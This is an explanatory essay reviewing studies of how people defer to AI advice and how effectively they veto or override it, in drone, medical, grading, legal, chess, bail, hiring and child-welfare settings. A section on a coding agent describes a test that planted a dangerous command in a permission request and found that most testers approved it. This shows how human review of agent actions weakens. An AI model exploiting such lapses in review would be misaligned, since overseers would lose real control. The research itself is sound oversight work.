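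That last change lowers *d*, the share of wrong advice a person objects to, even if she pays as much attention as before. Participants became more accurate as they learned from the AI and the feedback, so much of the change was an improvement. But someone who learns to think like the AI may also learn some of its mistakes, and she won't form an objection when it makes them.

### Giving way with no record at all

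If people defer to an adviser they know nothing about, a long run of successes can't be the only cause of a weak veto. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

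The robot's opinions were random, and participants never found out who had been right. It also told them that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 per cent of the time in the second (423 participants). In the first, their accuracy fell from 72 per cent before hearing from the robot to 54 per cent after it disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

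Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of drone strikes, according to UC Merced's *Study* (2024). The robot's appearance made little difference. A boxy machine that showed its verdicts as text changed people's answers almost as often as a humanlike one that talked and gestured.

Their uncertainty mattered more. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been about 66 per cent confident on average, compared with about 50 per cent for those who changed it. People who thought the robot was more intelligent also changed their answers more often. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although its answers were random. They may have been relying on a reputation that other AI systems had earned on other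 tasks.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied people who may have had no answer of their own to defend. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so following its advice was a mistake.

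In the first experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. Across the three later experiments, when no money was at stake, people answered about 28 per cent of questions correctly without the AI and 9 per cent with it. The AI must therefore have led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

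Having money at stake made people only slightly more careful. In another experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and saw a reminder of this with every question. Those with the AI consulted it less often than people with no money at stake, and they declined to answer 8 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. They still got only 16 per cent of the questions right. At those rates, they lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without the AI lost about half a cent.

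## Do habit and fear of blame stop people from objecting?

People in the film quiz could say that they didn't know, but few did once they could ask an AI. Many jobs make it just as easy not to form an opinion. A radiologist may read a program's finding before she looks at the scan, and a programmer may let a coding agent run a command without reading it. If the machine is wrong, they haven't dropped an objection, because they never formed one. Habit or fear of blame can cause this even if the machine has never surprised anyone with a right answer.

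### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists call the tendency to monitor a machine too little because it usually works *automation complacency*. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on it. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. The review also covers *automation bias*, in which people let a decision aid replace their own search for information. They then miss problems the aid doesn't flag, or act on its advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias, and teams were prone to it too.

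The rarer errors are, the more time it takes to find each one. Suppose the botanist needs two minutes to check a diagnosis and always spots a mistake when she checks. If the program gets 4 per cent of its answers wrong, she spends an average of 50 minutes checking for each error she finds. If it gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, she spends about 33 hours. Anyone with other work to do will start skipping checks long before errors become that rare.

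Someone who never skips a check will still miss a larger share of the errors when they are rare, if her aim is to be right as often as possible. Suppose each answer arouses some degree of suspicion in the botanist. Her suspicion averages 0 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, and in both cases it varies around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She objects whenever it passes a threshold. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong, and a missed error is as bad as a mistaken objection, her best threshold is

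threshold = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − *e*)/*e*]

When half the answers are wrong, the threshold is 1 and she catches 84 per cent of the errors. At an error rate of 4 per cent, the threshold rises to 2.6 and she catches 28 per cent. At one error in 1,000, she catches less than 1 per cent, although she looks as carefully as before. If a missed error is 40 times as bad as a mistaken objection, she should be more suspicious and catch about 90 per cent of the errors at the 4 per cent rate, and 27 per cent at one in 1,000.

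A weak effective veto is therefore not always a sign of carelessness. To test for carelessness, researchers need an error so obvious and harmful that anyone who read it would object.

### Clicking through permission requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked permission before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

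The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that people think about plans and approve commands without thinking. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and someone may reject a good one because she wants something else. Stronger evidence is that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for a certain kind of command, which gave up even their formal veto over those commands.

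Anthropic also ran an experiment with an obvious error. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them use Claude Code in a practice environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

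Nobody had told the testers that an earlier refusal was a mistake, so they weren't losing confidence in their own judgment. The experiment isolates the effect of repetition, which includes boredom, tiredness and the reasonable inference that the next request is probably harmless too. After 50 harmless requests, the chance that the next one is dangerous is 1 in 52 by Laplace's formula. That is high enough to justify reading one line of text when approving it could destroy a week's work. Repetition may not explain all of the decline, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

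Repetition during the session can't explain most of the approvals, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit from other software. They were also being paid to work on code that wasn't theirs, and had nothing to lose if it broke. Developers guarding their own projects might do better. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to let an automated check replace most of these requests, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. But even if ordinary users were three times as vigilant as its testers, they would stop only about two dangerous commands in five.

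### Approving less and interrupting more

An earlier study of the same product gives a more favourable picture of its users. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

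Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. The company suggests that experienced users may also have better instincts for when to interrupt.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. A user who approves every step can object by refusing a request. Once she stops getting requests, she has to interrupt to make the same objection, so interruptions would rise even if she objected no more often. Many interruptions also aren't objections. In a sample of 500,000, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to carry on alone. The people who reach 750 sessions also liked the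 agent enough to keep using it.

Fewer interventions don't always mean worse oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have had less to correct. As with the botanist's overrides, the count alone doesn't show whether oversight got worse, and the study didn't measure how many actions users should have stopped.

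Experienced users have probably kept much of their veto over the direction of the work but lost most of it over single commands. A programmer who sees the agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it a minute later and undo the damage, but she can't interrupt a command that deletes a database in a second. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about four in every 500 actions can't be undone, and a person who relies on interrupting has to anticipate those four.

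### Doctors who had the evidence in front of them

People might pay closer attention if they were experts and saw the result of every decision. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with two groups of physicians. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, because the drug worked no better for one group of patients than for the other.

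In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, so its true effectiveness was 50 on the researchers' 100-point scale. The 105 doctors treated 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others, and afterwards rated the drug's effectiveness at about 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. In the second experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. The 118 doctors treated 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second.

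Doctors who followed the AI saw only part of the evidence against it. A doctor who treats 89 per cent of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, which is too few to show how often such patients recover on their own. But this can't explain why doctors in the second experiment still thought the drug was moderately effective. The average doctor there left 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of them would have recovered anyway.

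The AI had no track record to defer to, and the doctors saw its label before they made each decision. It may not have mattered much that the label came from an AI. In an earlier experiment by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes with a classification that the researchers hadn't attributed to an AI. People may find it hard to notice that a label is meaningless once they have started acting on it.

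The doctors also had no medical knowledge to check the label against, because the disease and the drug were fictional. Doctors seem better at resisting wrong advice when they know the subject. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Explanations of the tool's wrong answers reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21 per cent, but primary care physicians didn't follow this pattern.

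### Teachers and the harsh grade

Grading schoolwork is also familiar work for teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The error in the grade was very easy to see, because each of the five answers was marked as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw only one, which deserved a 2. Half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and half that an AI had. They then gave their own grades.

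When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent of the gap under the human label. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

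Most of the failure therefore had nothing to do with AI. Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the grade corrected only about half of the three-point error when the grade was too harsh, and less when it was too generous. They stayed close to the number they were given. Teachers who thought the grade came from an AI corrected slightly less, but only when it was too harsh. Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence." Teachers who rated the AI's ability more highly left bigger errors in place, but they gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice.

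The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and no clear effect on the others. Monash Business School presents this as a warning about the people who promote AI in schools, but Goulas and colleagues caution that the differences between some of these groups are uncertain. Each teacher saw only one proposed grade, so the result can't have been caused by boredom or a run of successes. The teachers trusted the machine without good reason, as did the drone pilots who trusted a robot with random opinions.

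### The safer mistake

People who notice an error may still hesitate to act, because a failure can look worse after overruling a trusted system than after following it. If they follow bad advice, they share the blame with the system, the hospital that bought it and every colleague who would have done the same. They bear the blame alone if they overrule good advice, and the log contains the right answer they rejected.

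Fear of blame can distort the decision to override. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI is wrong, and either mistake would harm the patient equally. Under the earlier rule, she should override. But suppose she would get only half as much blame for wrongly following the AI as for wrongly overruling it. If a wrongful override brings one unit of blame, she can expect 0.4 units on average from overriding and 0.3 from following, so following the AI is safer for her even though it is worse for the patient.

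Legal scholars at first expected the law to discourage doctors from following an AI's advice to do something unusual, because courts judge negligence largely by what doctors normally do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this on 2,000 US adults, who read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, the doctor followed or overruled it, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the US and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

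| What the doctor did before the harm | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Overruled advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Followed advice to give an unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Overruled advice to give an unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

A doctor who overruled advice to give the standard dose also gave the patient an unusual one, so her low rating reflects both choices. Comparing the average of the two "followed" rows with the average of the two "overruled" rows removes this problem, because each average includes one standard and one unusual dose. On that measure, overruling the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 1.2 points in 2020. It lowered her rating by 0.4 points among US adults in 2023 and by 0.5 points among German physicians. Doctors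 who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose got no better ratings than those who followed the unusual advice.

Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common. By 2023 the incentive had apparently shrunk in the US, although people in both experiments still judged a doctor more harshly for overruling the AI.

### Radiologists before mock juries

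The penalty looks larger for a radiologist who misses something an AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, and 50 per cent did when an AI had also missed the bleeding. Nearly three quarters did when the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed.

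Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suspects that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect." In the case where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, half the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when told how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. An error rate probably helps a defendant only if it is higher than jurors would have guessed. If an AI almost never errs, telling jurors its error rate could make overruling it look even more reckless. None of these experiments varied the AI's track record, so this is still a guess. If it is right, a good record weakens the veto even in someone who still trusts her own judgment.

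Jurors may be punishing what looks like a failure to check more than the disagreement with the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a similar case in which a radiologist wrongly overruled the AI. She made the same mistake in both versions of the case, but 74.7 per cent sided with the patient when she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9 per cent when she had first read it without the AI and then again with it. The lower figure is close to the one for a radiologist who had no AI at all.

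Unlike mock jurors, who read a short story and decide alone, real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. But doctors can fear a lawsuit without knowing how it would end. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried about their legal position when they overruled the tool. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Only four of the 65 radiologists said they looked less closely at a scan after the AI had found nothing. That would be reassuring, but people's accounts of how much they rely on a machine can be misleading, as they were with the Dining Guru's players.

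None of this evidence shows how often fear of blame changes what a doctor does. Doctors also face some pressure to object, since they can be liable for following wrong advice too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The review endorses advice that doctors should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. Such a note would help a doctor who checked carefully and disagreed. But if she writes down a doubt, signs the AI's answer anyway and the patient comes to harm, her note becomes the best evidence against her. A doctor who expects to accept the AI's answer regardless is therefore legally safer if she never has the doubt, which gives her a reason not to check too closely.

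## Does overruling the machine make results better or worse?

A doctor who examines a scan and overrules the AI helps her patients only if she picks the right cases, because rejecting a right answer harms them. A good AI is right far more often than it is wrong, so she has many more chances to do harm than good.

### How well people must choose their overrides

Suppose an adviser is right on a share *a* of two-choice questions. A person overrides a share *w* of its wrong advice, which is her effective veto, and a share *r* of its right advice. Her overrides add (1 − *a*)*w* to the share of correct answers and take away *ar*, so they improve the results only if

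*w* / *r* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If the adviser is right 75 per cent of the time, she must reject wrong advice more than three times as often as right advice. For an adviser that is right 95 per cent of the time, the ratio is 19, and at 99 per cent it is 99. With the last of these, even someone who catches every error makes the results worse if she also rejects more than about 1 per cent of the right advice. Questions with more than two answers are harder still, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't help unless she replaces it with the right one. (All this treats the two mistakes as equally harmful. Where one is much worse, the cost threshold for an override applies.)

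The botanist's overrides did harm in her first year because she rejected wrong answers only about 19 times as often as right ones. She needed a ratio of 24 to avoid doing harm.

The used-car buyers in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) fell much further short. Each of 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices in 16 car listings were reasonable or too high. They saw an AI's opinion next to the photographs and specifications, and never learned who was right. The researchers got the correct answers from three automotive experts and chose listings on which the AI was right exactly 75 per cent of the time. The table converts the results to 1,000 decisions.

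| | AI was right | AI was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 208 | 97 | 305 |
| Correct final answers | 542 | 97 | 639 |

Participants scored about 64 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting all the advice. They rejected 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice, which was better than overriding the same number of answers at random, which would have scored about 60 per cent. But right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so to match the score from accepting everything, they needed to reject wrong advice at three times the rate they rejected right advice, and they rejected it at only 1.4 times the rate.

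In the bell-curve model of the botanist's suspicion, wrong answers aroused 2 standard deviations more suspicion than right ones. The car buyers' overrides correspond to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. When the gap is that small and the advice is right three times in four, the best policy is to accept nearly all of it.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to help participants choose better. Some saw separate AI verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. People who saw only the overall verdict were right 61.8 per cent of the time and rejected 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice. Those who saw everything were right 66.9 per cent of the time but rejected only 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice. Their results improved because they agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

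Showing people the AI's two separate verdicts had its effect on listings where the verdicts matched, cutting the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5 to 25 per cent. The match was no reason to trust the advice more, because both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had arranged for the AI to be no more accurate when they matched.

### Human and engine teams in chess

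Chess players have been testing whether a person can improve on a stronger machine since soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a chess program, a format Kasparov called advanced chess. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier. He thought the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

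Between 2005 and 2008, eight large online "freestyle" chess tournaments let people use engines however they liked. Two American amateurs with three computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method for using their machines could beat both an engine alone and strong players who used their machines badly.

Tournament results depend partly on luck, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, examined the moves themselves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he analysed the games with Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013. He measured how often players chose the move Stockfish rated best and how much, on average, their moves worsened the position by Stockfish's evaluation. As a third measure, he adjusted this average error for how far ahead one side already was, because players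 make larger errors in lopsided positions.

Regan compared 850 performances by freestyle entrants with almost the same number by engines alone from the same years. The freestyle entrants produced 8 of the 10 best performances at matching Stockfish's moves, and 85 of the best 100. On the two measures of error, they had slightly less than half of the top places.

The error comparison may have unfairly favoured the engines. Their best results came from a series of matches that gave them two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle players had between 60 and 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. Regan's method could also count an exceptionally good move by either side as a mistake, because Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move and might have needed longer to find its strengths.

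Human and machine teams kept their advantage over machines in chess for far longer than the two or three months Altman described to the Federal Reserve conference. Amateurs won a freestyle tournament with engines eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and Regan's figures suggest that over the next three years the teams were still at least roughly level with engines playing alone. Altman has better support for saying that the advantage didn't last, though it faded too gradually to date.

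### What a person adds when every game is drawn

Correspondence chess players have days to consider each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws. In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), the former US correspondence champion Wolff Morrow said draws were becoming more common because players prepared so thoroughly that some openings were effectively solved. He predicted that within 25 years a cautious player with the strongest engine and a good database would play practically perfect chess.

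Morrow still thought the human mattered. He was using the same computer he had owned since 2008. He said that someone who only copied an engine's moves could reach a fairly decent rating but not the top. He would play out the engine's suggestions, go back to look for alternatives, and have the engine analyze moves it hadn't suggested. Sometimes he chose a move that the engine didn't rate highest. He was certain that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, would not beat him in a correspondence game.

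Some readers of the interview disagreed. One wrote that chess ability was largely irrelevant to playing with an engine, and pointed out that Anson Williams, among the best at it, had been rated only 1600, which is ordinary club strength. Another thought that Morrow was good at searching through computer analysis but that it was silly to pretend he contributed any chess ability.

Jon Edwards, a recent correspondence world champion, defends the human's role by citing a game that lasted 119 moves. To make progress, he needed his opponent to advance a particular pawn one square, and he spent 38 moves forcing it. He believes no computer would have found the plan, which was too long for an engine's search. But the game was only a draw, and his two wins in that championship final reportedly came when one opponent entered the wrong move and another left the tournament.

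Draws can't settle the argument, because a person who corrects a rare engine error and a person who adds nothing will both draw almost every game. A better test would match an expert using an engine against a novice who always plays the same engine's first choice on the same hardware. But Morrow's description suggests that he seldom overrules the machine on judgment alone. When he has an objection, he makes the engine analyse it, and can then drop it or keep it for a reason he has checked. A person could be useful in this way without being good at overriding advice on judgment alone.

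### Engine verdicts that players can't explain

Most chess players accept an engine's evaluation first and look for the reason later. Tournament broadcasts show the evaluation as a bar, and when it drops, commentators often call the last move a mistake before they know why. For positions with seven or fewer pieces, players can look up the result of perfect play in a database called a tablebase. Some tablebase wins take more than 500 moves and make no sense to anyone, but nobody disputes them, because the programs that built the tablebases worked backwards from every possible checkmate.

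A grandmaster may agree with a chess engine that a move is best and still avoid it. The engine's evaluation assumes that an engine will also play the rest of the game, but she would have to find the next ten moves herself.

Players also know some types of position where engines are often wrong. The best known is the *fortress*, where the side with fewer pieces sets up a defence that the other side can't break. An engine searches a limited number of moves ahead, finds the extra pieces still on the board, and reports a winning advantage. In 2017 the Penrose Institute published an extreme example. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns, and ordinary engines evaluated the position as an easy win for Black. But the queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light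 squares.

A player who suspects a fortress can let the engine play on. If its evaluation stays high for 30 moves but it makes no progress, she is probably right. Overruling the engine on this evidence is much easier to justify than overruling it on a general feeling that it has gone wrong, because engines can be inaccurate enough in blocked positions that a modest player's objections are worth acting on.

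Being told the best move may not teach a player to judge such cases. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, had 60 non-experts play simple endgames against Stockfish on three consecutive days. Between unaided games, participants practised in one of four groups. The first had no guidance, and the second saw the engine's best move highlighted. The third also saw a reason that a program derived from the engine's evaluation, and the fourth saw reasons that could also mention captures, checks and checkmates.

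In the games without help, people who had seen only the best moves did not do significantly better than those who had practised alone. Only the group given the fullest reasons for the moves won significantly more often than either. Those players may mainly have learned to look for checkmate, since every position allowed a win in fewer than five moves. The experiment measured how well people played alone, so it gives no direct evidence about overrides, but it does suggest that people learn little about why a machine's moves are right from seeing the moves alone.

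### Bail judges

Chess players can use a stronger engine to check whether an override was a mistake. A judge who jails a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation may never find out, because the defendant has no chance to flee or commit a crime. She can therefore remain confident in her decision without ever seeing that the algorithm's surprising answer was right.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way round this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law required judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations overall, including 12 per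 cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

A judge might override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient than its designers. To rule this out, the researchers held each judge's release rate fixed. If she released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared the misconduct among those people with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Some of the people the algorithm would have released had stayed in jail, so the researchers estimated how the whole group would have behaved from the results of judges who released nearly everyone below a given risk score. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

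On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent beat it. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and in similar kinds of cases, but they made different use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

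Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges were good much more reliably than they could identify which ones, because the figures for individual judges were too imprecise. The good judges had similar experience and political affiliations to the rest, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court that wanted to let only good judges override the algorithm would therefore need far more data on each judge, or some other test of skill.

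### Hiring managers

Employers can see how long their hires stay, but the managers who chose them may not have that information. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of these workers left within 99 days, although the companies spent weeks training them. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to consider the rating but didn't require them to follow it.

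Workers stayed about 25 per cent longer after the test was introduced. But some managers often made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant over a green one. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who left 6 to 7 per cent sooner, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location. If managers had overruled the test only when they had useful information that the test didn't capture, more exceptions should have led to better hires.

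Hoffman and colleagues could see whom managers hired but not whom they had offered jobs. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned her down would look as though she had ignored the test. The researchers therefore compared applicants whom managers passed over but hired in a later month with the applicants chosen ahead of them. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only about 4 per cent longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance.

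In the six companies that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. The researchers warn that managers' judgment may be more useful in skilled jobs or where people work in teams. These managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn that the test had been right.

### Workers who caught a faulty score

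Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored each case from 1 to 20, using data such as earlier welfare involvement and criminal history. It marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject one.

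The county later found a fault that had fed the program some incorrect data, often zeros where a family had a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

Workers were especially good at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The investigations supported their judgment, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low and for 15 per cent of the others.

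They were less good at rejecting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43 per cent of the cases that the program had marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 34 per cent of all cases marked as mandatory. They were about as weak as the car buyers at telling bad advice from good, although the need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some workers from rejecting false alarms they had noticed.

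The workers didn't avoid the program's errors simply by ignoring it. After it arrived, the share of the highest-risk cases that they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the calls themselves, could still look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. This was an unusually favourable test of the veto, because the fault damaged the program's information but not the workers'. They only had to notice facts that the program was missing, rather than judge the same facts better than it did. The researchers also counted a score as wrong when it differed from what the program would have given with correct data, so the study can't show whether workers would catch the errors of a program that was working properly.

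### Counsellors who knew their students

College counsellors may also know things that an algorithm doesn't. At Georgia State University, a program warned staff which students were at risk of dropping out, and the staff met the students and decided what to do. In a randomised trial, students in the program were more likely to graduate within six years than students who received ordinary counselling. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, asked how much the counsellors' own judgment had contributed to this result.

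Their records covered 5,269 meetings, in which counsellors chose from a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a student's timetable or sending her to a careers service. The researchers looked for actions that were related to students' later grades or persistence after allowing for everything an algorithm could have known. Such a link suggests that the counsellor was responding to something an algorithm could not have known. Five kinds of action showed this link, and they made up about two thirds of all actions taken. Counsellors' notes often mentioned money troubles, family circumstances and career plans.

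Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing the test doesn't prove expertise. A counsellor might notice that a student is struggling and respond with something useless, and her action would still be related to the student's grades. The program also ran at ten other institutions, none of which saw a significant benefit. It only issued warnings, so the counsellors had no recommendation to overrule. The study shows that people can hold information a machine lacks, but it doesn't measure how well they override a machine's advice.

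### The average over many experiments

The field studies agree with each other more than their headline findings suggest. People who improved results by overruling a machine usually had information it lacked, while those who relied on their own reading of the same facts mostly made results worse. Experiments can test more directly whether a person with an AI does better than the AI alone, because researchers can measure each separately.

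*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments from 2020 to 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper gives each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

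On average, people with an AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When the human was better than the AI, the combination beat the human by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from a single study, with the same kind of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, better than either did alone. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, a person's veto is least useful when the AI is better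 at the task than she is, which is also when its mistakes are hardest for people to catch.

Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its explanations, made no significant difference on average, but the kind of task did. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options. They may have done better when people created something, such as a text or an image, but only 34 results were of this kind and the gain could be due to chance.

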